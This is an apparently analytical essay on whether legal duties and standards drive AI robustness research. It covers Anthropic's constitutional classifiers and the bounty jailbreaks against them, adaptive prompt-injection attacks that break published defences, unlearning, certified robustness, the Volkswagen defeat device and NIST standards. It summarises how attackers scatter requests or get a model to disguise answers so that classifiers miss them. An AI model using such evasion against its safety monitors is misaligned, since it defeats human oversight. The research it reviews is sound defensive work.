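In a footnote to the full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues say they did the work as part of their commitments under the policy. Their defence adds two models, one to classify what users send and one to classify the main model's answers. To train them, the team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated example conversations of both kinds, and the team disguised many of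 them in the ways attackers do before training the classifiers on them. The output classifier updates its score with every word or fragment of a word, so it can cut off an answer halfway through.

Researchers cannot count "persistent attempts," so the team needed a substitute. They reasoned that building a weapon takes many steps and that a novice, unable to check the answers, needs reliable help with nearly all of them, so the danger lies mainly in universal jailbreaks. These are single strategies that extract detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. This was a sensible reading of the policy, and it gave the researchers a measurable problem. It also narrowed the work by excluding attacks that extract only one harmful answer.

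Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, but nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report looked like a success, but the classifier had worked, and a fault in the surrounding software had kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered. The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

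A second version fixed most of that. The team tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, including some designed to get around classifiers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But the attacks were prepared in advance, whereas human attackers can change tactics when an attempt fails.

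In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week with eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. The system held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The set-up favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough, which no real weapon-maker would have, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the requirement was robustness to persistent attempts, and participants broke the system in less than a week.

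In May 2025, Anthropic switched the classifiers on for a released model, Claude Opus 4, at first only against biological weapons. The company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, though it had not determined that the model did. Through its paid testing programme and other red teaming, it had by then found a few more potentially effective jailbreaks and fixes for them.

The research continued after the requirement took effect. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two general weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker could scatter a request through a long, innocent-looking text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Two attacks of this general kind also made the model less accurate, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a test of hard science questions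 from 74% to 32% and 49%. But the damage varied so much between attacks that there was probably one that did less damage.

Their remedy was a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. This increased computation by half, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to that classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula that reuses the main model's internal calculations and so adds almost no computation. Probes also tend to make different mistakes from separate classifiers, so combining the two catches more than either does alone.

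Paid testers attacked each design. In the table, an attack counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
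| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, and the gain in robustness is probably real but less certain than it looks. If the final design had been as vulnerable as the first, testers should have found three or four high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none by luck about one time in nine. The testers' rewards and questions also changed between rounds. Outside experts found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools, though no tester in the programme did. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

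Anthropic has since added another layer, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), in which the model rates the safety of each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier finds, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

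Safeguards can inconvenience users. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking it "What is protein?" led to a switch to a weaker model. Even a good defence protects only the traffic it covers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company disclosed in August that the filters had been off for these chats for 11 months.

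It is unclear how much of this the policy caused. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company developed the classifiers in order to comply. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months and that some companies have since built classifiers against bioweapons. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that its policy worked. The footnote in the research paper is better evidence because it dates from a year earlier, before anyone was assessing the policy's record. Neither source shows what would have happened without the policy. A company worried enough to write such a policy might have built the classifiers anyway, and competitors may have built similar defences because they faced the same threat.

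The same document shows where technology forcing breaks down. Anthropic thought the safeguards for the next levels might be "outright impossible" for one company to achieve alone. It also thought that defining them so that compliance was easy would defeat the purpose, so it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's own commitments include keeping the classifiers on models past the weapons thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that, to outsiders, the point of the old levels was to bind Anthropic. Congress loosened its car targets too, but it had to pass a law in public, and the carmakers could not loosen the targets themselves.

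### The right to erasure

Privacy law contains a legal duty that helped create a research field. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is simple, but if a former borrower's record helped train the lender's scoring model, its influence remains in the model after the row is deleted. Retraining a large model for every request would be prohibitively expensive.

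Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence more cheaply. Researchers gave the goal a precise form. If A is the training procedure, D the data, z the record to erase and U the unlearning procedure, then they want

U(A(D), D, z) ≈ A(D without z)

The repaired model should be practically indistinguishable from one that never saw the erased record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes an exact method that splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a small model on each and lets them vote. An erasure request then requires retraining only one of the 20 models. This is rarely practical for large language models, so most later work uses approximate methods.

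Cao and Yang had published the basic idea in 2015, before the regulation existed, but Delaney and colleagues report that unlearning research first gained traction in response to privacy concerns such as the right to erasure. They also report that a Google DeepMind competition for new methods drew more than a thousand teams. Other researchers then adapted unlearning for a purpose lawmakers had not planned, removing dangerous knowledge from models. They cut a model's score on questions about biological and cyber weapons to nearly the level of random guessing, with little loss of performance elsewhere.

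To check whether unlearning satisfies the law, researchers often run a membership inference attack on the erased record. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (Hayes et al., 2024) showed that the usual tests, which used one attack for every record, were much weaker than attacks tailored to each record. It also found that some unlearning methods protected certain people's records while making others easier to detect.

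Cooper and colleagues (2024) made a more basic criticism in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. A model that has lost a record may still produce the same information by generalising from other data it learned. A filter may block that output while the record's influence remains in the model. The law governs what happens to a person's information, and neither removing the record nor filtering the output alone guarantees the result a judge or policymaker might expect.

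The regulation thus drew people and money towards a hard problem without specifying what would count as a solution. Researchers supplied a definition they could prove theorems about. The definition was good for the science, but a company that relied on it for compliance would be taking a legal risk.

### Papers that cite the AI Act

Some work on robustness already names the AI Act as a motive. Hamon and Junklewitz, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wrote *Putting Adversarial Machine Learning to the Test* (2022) when the Act was still a proposal. They complained that much of the literature studied tiny mathematical changes to inputs that had little to do with real attacks. Real attackers won't compute a subtle perturbation if an easier, cruder trick works. With regulation on its way, Hamon and Junklewitz wanted the field to study realistic attackers and whole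 systems.

Two years later, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) addressed compliance directly in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, which cites Article 15(5) and adapts a method from safety engineering. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim, such as "this system resists jailbreaks", to the evidence for it and to known objections. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues assume that some attacks will succeed, so their cases can include new attacks that defeat an earlier claim, which the developer must then answer with new evidence. They work through one example for systems that write code and one for systems that write ordinary text. The paper offers a way to organise evidence, but no new defence or measurement of one.

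*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a free testing toolkit that includes more than 50 attacks and can map its results to the AI Act and two other frameworks. The paper's most useful result, which is unrelated to law, is that leading image classifiers' robustness averaged over several kinds of attack was 23.5 percentage points higher than their robustness against the worst of them.

The credit-scoring study by Niewzwaag and colleagues belongs in this group too. These papers show that the law affects how researchers frame their work and perhaps which systems they choose. They are weak evidence that it has led to more research, because citing a law is an easy way to make a paper look relevant. The first three also tend towards methods for testing and documentation, as one would expect when rules require proof.

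### Would companies do this work anyway?

Sceptics reply that companies already have business reasons to make their systems robust. A lender doesn't want fraud rings to learn how to fool its scoring model, and an AI company doesn't want news reports that its chatbot helped a poisoner. On this view, a legal duty adds paperwork to work that companies would have done anyway.

Surveys of ordinary companies give this reply little support, though the ones with the clearest findings are several years old. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Mink and colleagues (2023), in *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"*, asked 21 data scientists and engineers why companies so seldom deployed defences. The reasons included weak support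 from employers, difficulty judging the risk, and organisational goals that favoured other work.

In a survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found that the number of defences depended on whether an organisation had faced threats or expected to become a target. This is roughly what the underinvestment model predicts, since a company that considers only its own exposure ignores the harm to others. But many of these companies may simply have faced little danger, in which case low spending was correct. The surveys also predate the spread of AI systems that read documents and act on them, so companies may care more today.

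Frontier developers are a different case. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten were about robustness, which they defined to include unusual inputs as well as deliberate attacks, and 31 were about learning from human feedback. The researchers suspect that the companies do more robustness work than they publish, because publishing a defence can help attackers defeat it.

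They then asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research in reputation, regulation and usefulness. Robustness did fairly well because it prevents embarrassing failures and lets companies sell into higher-stakes settings such as surgery and driving, though it sometimes lowers peak performance. Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for companies to do much less of it in future. Their list of neglected topics that need outside money includes safety by design and the interaction of many AI systems, but not robustness.

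This is a serious point against the case for obligations, at least for the largest developers, but it isn't decisive. Regulation was one of the three incentives behind the forecast, so the forecast partly assumes the pressure whose effect is in dispute. It also rests on judgement about incentives, not on a comparison of companies with and without a duty. And it covers only the amount of work, while the Anthropic case suggests that a requirement can also set the target and the deadline.

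Obligations therefore probably change behaviour most at companies like the lender, which do little today. Those companies are also the least likely to respond with research, because they can buy existing defences, but they may need research where those defences do not work. For example, a lender that had to prove resilience against random corruption as well as the one-step attack could not simply buy the adversarial training used in the Lending Club experiment, and would have to pay someone to find a better method.

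## What happens when research is aimed at passing a test

A requirement makes the lender pay for a better defence only if the test can distinguish a good defence from a bad one. That is difficult for robustness, because passing a test shows that the attempted attacks failed but is weak evidence about other attacks.

Accuracy is easier to test than robustness to attack. If a scorer makes no mistakes on 300 loans picked at random, the lender can be 95% confident that the scorer's error rate on similar loans is below about 1%, because a scorer with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes on 300 loans only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this assumes that future loans resemble the sample, and attackers don't pick their inputs at random. If one altered application in a million fools the scorer, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a fraud ring that finds it can use it repeatedly.

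### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

The cheapest test is a fixed attack suite, a published list of attacks that every tester runs unchanged. AgentDojo, a popular suite for AI agents (systems that act by calling software tools), has 97 tasks and 629 test cases that each contain an injected instruction, according to Talluri. An adaptive tester instead studies the defence, works out why the listed attacks fail, and changes them.

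Suppose the lender's scorer uses only two figures, both in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt

A lender approves applications that score 45 or more. An applicant with an income of 31 and debts of 8 scores 38, so the lender refuses. The lender's test suite contains only the one-step gradient attack, with a step of 2. The attack raises the income to 33 and lowers the debts to 6, which brings the score to 48, and the lender approves.

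To stop this, the lender rounds both figures to the nearest 5 before scoring. The applicant's figures become 30 and 10, for a score of 30. A tiny change in income no longer changes the rounded income, so the gradient is zero. The one-step attack then has no direction to move in and leaves the application unchanged. The same happens with almost every other application, so the attack success rate is 0% and the system passes.

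A tester who knows about the rounding uses the unrounded formula to choose which way to change each figure. With the same step of 2, the figures become 33 and 6 again, which round to 35 and 5. The score is 55, and the lender approves. The attack raised this applicant's score by 10 points before the lender added the rounding defence and now raises it by 25. If incomes and debts are spread evenly across whole numbers, the rounding stops the attack completely for 36% of applicants and makes it more effective for 40%.

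### The record of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found the same weakness in real defences. They examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence, sometimes by accident, left gradient attacks without a useful direction. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's inventors had set on the attacker. Four of the defences, when used alone, had 0% accuracy on altered images. A version of adversarial training held up as its inventors had claimed, but its accuracy under attack was only 47%.

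Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, one of which is that random changes find weaknesses that gradient attacks miss. The lender could have caught its mistake by testing random changes, since some of up to 2 would have got past the rounding.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences their inventors tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using only known tools, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they took from leading conferences. They picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

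The lesson did not carry over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, judged that testing of language-model defences was worse than it had been for image defences a decade earlier. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

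Their general method was to propose an attack, score how close it came, use the best attempts to write new ones, and repeat. Depending on the version, the attacks came from gradients, a language model trained by trial and error, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, or people. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The table shows some results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search had up to 800 tries per scenario.

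| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive search succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
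| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard have perfect scores against the fixed attack, but both make the agent noticeably worse at its job. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. A buyer who relied on the fixed attack could not have used those results to choose between the defences.

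Nasr and colleagues left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any outside data, because injections in that data cannot change the plan, though this design suits only some tasks. Their results therefore apply mainly to defences that depend on a model to resist or recognise an attack. Newer work is consistent with this. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks, five defences had held the fixed attack's success rate near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against four of them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging, though known secrets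 are presumably easier to filter than a bad credit decision.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, averaged across several defences on a small open model, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% under fixed attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

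### Human and automated attackers

Human red teaming can find attacks that no program has found. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

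People also catch errors in scoring. One attacking program learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Human testing is expensive, and its results depend on who takes part. If a competition ends without a successful attack, the system may be robust, or the best attackers may not have entered.

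Adaptive attacks can now be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not be. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented attack algorithms better than more than 30 existing ones, and proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence. Adaptive testing should therefore get cheaper, at least for organisations that can afford to run strong models.

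By autumn 2026, successful attacks on the best models were also becoming scarce. Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a large public competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). To find out whether the problem was solved, the Google DeepMind team built 100 scenarios in which an agent does a job for its user and a tool's reply contains text meant to make it use an unrelated tool. In one, the user books a tutoring session and the injected text is meant to make the agent record someone's blood pressure. The team kept the attacker's goals harmless so that a model could not pass just by recognising something dangerous. The attacker was a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario.

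Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the swarm in 87 of 100 scenarios when the swarm had 150 tries and in 66 when it had the full budget. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash) each resisted in only one. The swarm in these tests also ran on Gemini 4 Argon. When the swarm ran on any of three weaker Gemini models instead, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 tries.

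These figures probably overstate the danger to a finished product, because the researchers had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini models. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left those protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A variant of their attack, run on a different model with only 25 tries, succeeded in six of the scenarios.

### Mathematical certificates

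A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to an input up to a given size, the radius, can alter the model's answer. Researchers can use it in place of a search for attacks. They usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius.

The lender's original formula, without rounding, is simple enough to certify by hand. If neither figure changes by more than r, the score can rise by at most 2r + 3r = 5r. The refused applicant scored 38 and needs 7 more points, so changing each figure by less than 1.4, or €1,400, cannot turn the refusal into an approval. The one-step attack succeeded because its step of 2 was larger than 1.4.

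Neural networks are too complicated for such a calculation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by adding random noise to many copies of an image, classifying each copy, and taking the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most likely answer has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, then the answer cannot change within the radius

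R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3. These radii are small, since a change of size 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps on a 255-step scale. Estimating the probabilities for each image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. More noise allows larger radii but makes the model less accurate on untouched images.

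Newer methods have reduced some of these problems. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) made certification nearly ten times faster. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead built networks with a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Their certificates need no random sampling, and their image models have one to two billion parameters, compared with 32 million or fewer in most earlier systems of this type.

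Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate covers the stability of an answer, not its correctness. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything would earn a certificate for every input. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified. If a loan applicant overstates their income by €10,000 and the lender then certifies the approval, the certificate protects the wrong decision. The paper warns that some certificates may amount to "security theater", especially for users who don't know these limits.

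*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certificates are a minimum requirement for security-critical systems and a way out of the cycle of defence and attack. This argument is reasonable for the lender's scorer, whose inputs are numbers that an applicant might change slightly. It is much weaker for the language model, because an instruction hidden in a bank statement is not a small change in any useful sense.

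### How a pass mark steers research

The AI Act sets no pass mark for robustness, so nobody can yet measure how a legal pass mark affects research. The available evidence concerns benchmarks that researchers adopted voluntarily and suggests three likely effects.

When research is aimed at passing a test, developers tune their defences to the benchmark. MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. They note that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that making a detector 10% better on a fixed benchmark typically makes it no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. If so, a company could spend years raising its score with little gain in security.

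Researchers may also choose narrow threat models because they are easy to measure. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, limits its claims to attacks written without knowledge of the defended model, the setting its three benchmarks use. It also reports an adaptive attack, but does not count the attack's failure as evidence of robustness because the attacking program never received a useful signal. A company seeking to pass an audit would have less reason to be so careful. Concentrating on one threat can also leave others open. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 image models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack.

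The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of attack. If a rule required a model to resist in 90% of the scenarios that Kurakin and colleagues built, Gemini 4 Argon would pass with 100% against a weaker Gemini attacker. It would fail with 87% against a copy of itself, and with 66% if that copy had more tries. The draft European standard has a heading on what the attacker knows, but the attacker's skill and budget also affect the score.

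Finally, companies may fill in checklists instead of running experiments. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into guiding questions for developers of recruitment systems. The questions help developers gather evidence and think about their design, but a company could answer them without learning how its system fails. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation of their toolkit to future work.

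More precise rules would not necessarily solve this. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical image classifiers, one for kidney cancer and one for signs of tuberculosis. Researchers tested the first against six kinds of deliberate attack and the second on patients from a different country. Both tests were sensible, but neither would have suited the other system. Tamponi and colleagues fear that standards general enough to cover every system will lead to superficial compliance. But a standard that specifies exact tests gives developers a target to tune for, and benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

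### The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-documented example of a product built to pass a test. In 2014, researchers from West Virginia University published exhaust measurements from diesel cars driven on American roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted between 5 and 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device", software that recognised the laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

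A manufacturer can adapt to the way it is inspected. The official emissions test followed a published driving pattern, so Volkswagen knew exactly what its software had to recognise. Repeating that test would never have exposed the fraud, which outsiders found by using a different one.

A machine-learning system can show a similar gap between its performance in tests and in real use without fraud, as the Lending Club transformer did when it learned to recognise the one-step attack. The developers of most broken defences were probably mistaken, not dishonest, and many released their code so that others could check it. Volkswagen had working emission controls to switch back on, whereas the developer of a broken defence may have nothing better to offer. The Volkswagen case is therefore good evidence that a predictable test can reward deception, but weaker evidence about how often AI developers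 would deceive.

### The case for a weak common test

A weak test can still reveal vulnerabilities in systems that nobody has tested. The fixed attack in the table, a single standard template, succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% of the time. A lender that had never tested its document reader would learn something important from running it. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and the résumé study suggests that many real attackers are unsophisticated.

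An agreed measure can also organise a field. AutoAttack, released in 2020, is a standard set of four attacks on image classifiers that needs no tuning. Its creators re-tested more than 50 defended models and, according to Talluri, found that all but one were less robust than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack then became the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking, so developers can less easily make a defence look strong by testing it against a weak attack. The ranking is not fully reliable, since newer attacks have changed some positions.

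Certified accuracy has organised its part of the field even better. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, at radius 1 under one common measure of changes. They are 33% for a method from 2019, and 39% and 59% for two methods from 2020. Because these figures rest on proofs, a developer can't raise them by picking a weaker attacker, though a regulator would still have to make sure the radius was large enough to matter.

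Language models have no equally good common test. Kurakin and colleagues report that most developers of adaptive attacks release neither their code nor their attacking models, for fear of misuse. The one reproducible open tool they found succeeded in 2 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while their own succeeded in 6. As a result, good models often already pass the tests that everyone can share.

On balance, a weak common test is better than none for companies that do no testing, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof of security. For the lender, a fixed suite would be a cheap first step and might show that it needs a better defence. A frontier developer can often pass the same suite before any law requires it to, so the requirement would lead to little new research there.

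## How security standards have advanced or frozen defences

Mandatory tests of AI systems are too new to have a track record, but other parts of computer security have worked under binding standards for decades. The longest record is in US federal cryptography, where the government decides which ciphers its agencies may use and which products they may use to run them. The selection of ciphers has stimulated a great deal of research, but the product approval process has often delayed security fixes.

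### Choosing ciphers in public

US federal agencies must protect sensitive unclassified data with algorithms that NIST has approved. Banks and software companies usually adopt the same algorithms, so a cipher that NIST approves can end up in use worldwide.

The first approved cipher, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, came out of a fairly closed process. IBM designed it with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and kept some of the design reasoning secret for years. The cipher's keys had only 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

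NIST chose the replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) through an open competition. In 1997 it published draft requirements for comment and then invited entries from any country. Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and its own analysis of the cipher's strength, and agree to charge no royalties if it won. NIST published 15 candidates in 1998. Cryptographers, including the rival teams, then spent two years trying to break them and presented their results at public conferences. NIST cut the field to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published a report explaining why. Rijndael has been the federal standard since 2001, under the name Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

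Attacks on hash functions prompted the next competition. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be practically impossible. In 2004 and 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found such pairs for one widely used function and a shortcut for finding them in SHA-1, then a federal standard. NIST received 64 entries for a new function in 2008 and picked the winner, now called SHA-3, in 2012.

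The third competition concerned public-key cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. NIST called for replacements in 2016 and published 69 candidates the following year. Researchers broke several within weeks. Two others lasted until 2022:

- Rainbow, a scheme for digital signatures, was one of three signature finalists. In February, Ward Beullens of IBM Research recovered the secret key for its lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. NIST dropped it in July.
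- SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on encryption keys, had just advanced to a fourth round. Later that July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven recovered a key for its lowest security level in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem that a pure mathematician had published in 1997. The method behind SIKE had by then survived 11 years of scrutiny.

Both attacks came before any agency had to use the schemes. NIST published the first three finished post-quantum standards in 2024, nearly eight years after it called for proposals.

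These competitions offered no prize money. Designers wanted the adoption that comes with a federal standard, and attackers wanted publications, so the mandate encouraged both designing and attacking algorithms. But the mandate may explain the adoption better than the research. Volunteers ran a Password Hashing Competition from 2013 to 2015 with no legal requirement behind it, and it still drew 24 entries and produced a widely used algorithm, Argon2.

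NIST's record was worse when it skipped the open contest. In 2006 it approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports based on leaked NSA documents.

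### Approving the products that run them

Even a strong cipher runs on software or hardware that can contain mistakes. A separate federal standard, FIPS 140, covers this software and hardware, known as cryptographic modules. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory sends a report to a validation programme at NIST. Reviewers there send back questions, and the programme issues a certificate once the laboratory has answered them. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives an analyst's estimate that the process costs $200,000 or more and takes 18 to 30 months.

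The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a mistake in the OpenSSL library that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. A provider with such a flaw in a validated module can keep the certified, vulnerable version or install a fix that has no certificate. *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024), a notice from FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies, cites government figures showing that attackers use 42% of known exploited vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

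Validating a cryptographic module can take about a year. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon encryption engine, taken from daily copies of NIST's list, shows that the module waited 329 days for a review to begin. The review took 48 days and ended in June 2026. Sec-certs also shows an Intel module waiting 250 days and then taking 91 more to finish. NIST (2025) called the process "heavily manual" and out of step with the industry's speed. It has since worked with Apple, Amazon, Cisco and others to automate parts of the process, which Celi, Calis and colleagues describe in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

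The backlog was once worse. By February 2024, about two years after reviewers began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, it had produced only 19 validations, according to the consultancy Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST then cleared part of the queue by offering interim certificates to vendors already in it. These lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review, according to the testing laboratory atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*.

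sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in the queue on 24 July 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* shows 181 on 30 November. Of the 172 that NIST names, 69 were under review, 52 were waiting for a laboratory to answer comments, and only 13 were "pending review". ABI Research's figure of nearly two years before a review can begin therefore looks out of date. Much of the delay now seems to happen earlier, at the laboratories. NIST's *IUT List* shows another 226 modules there, some since March 2024, although NIST has little information on how actively their vendors are pursuing validation.

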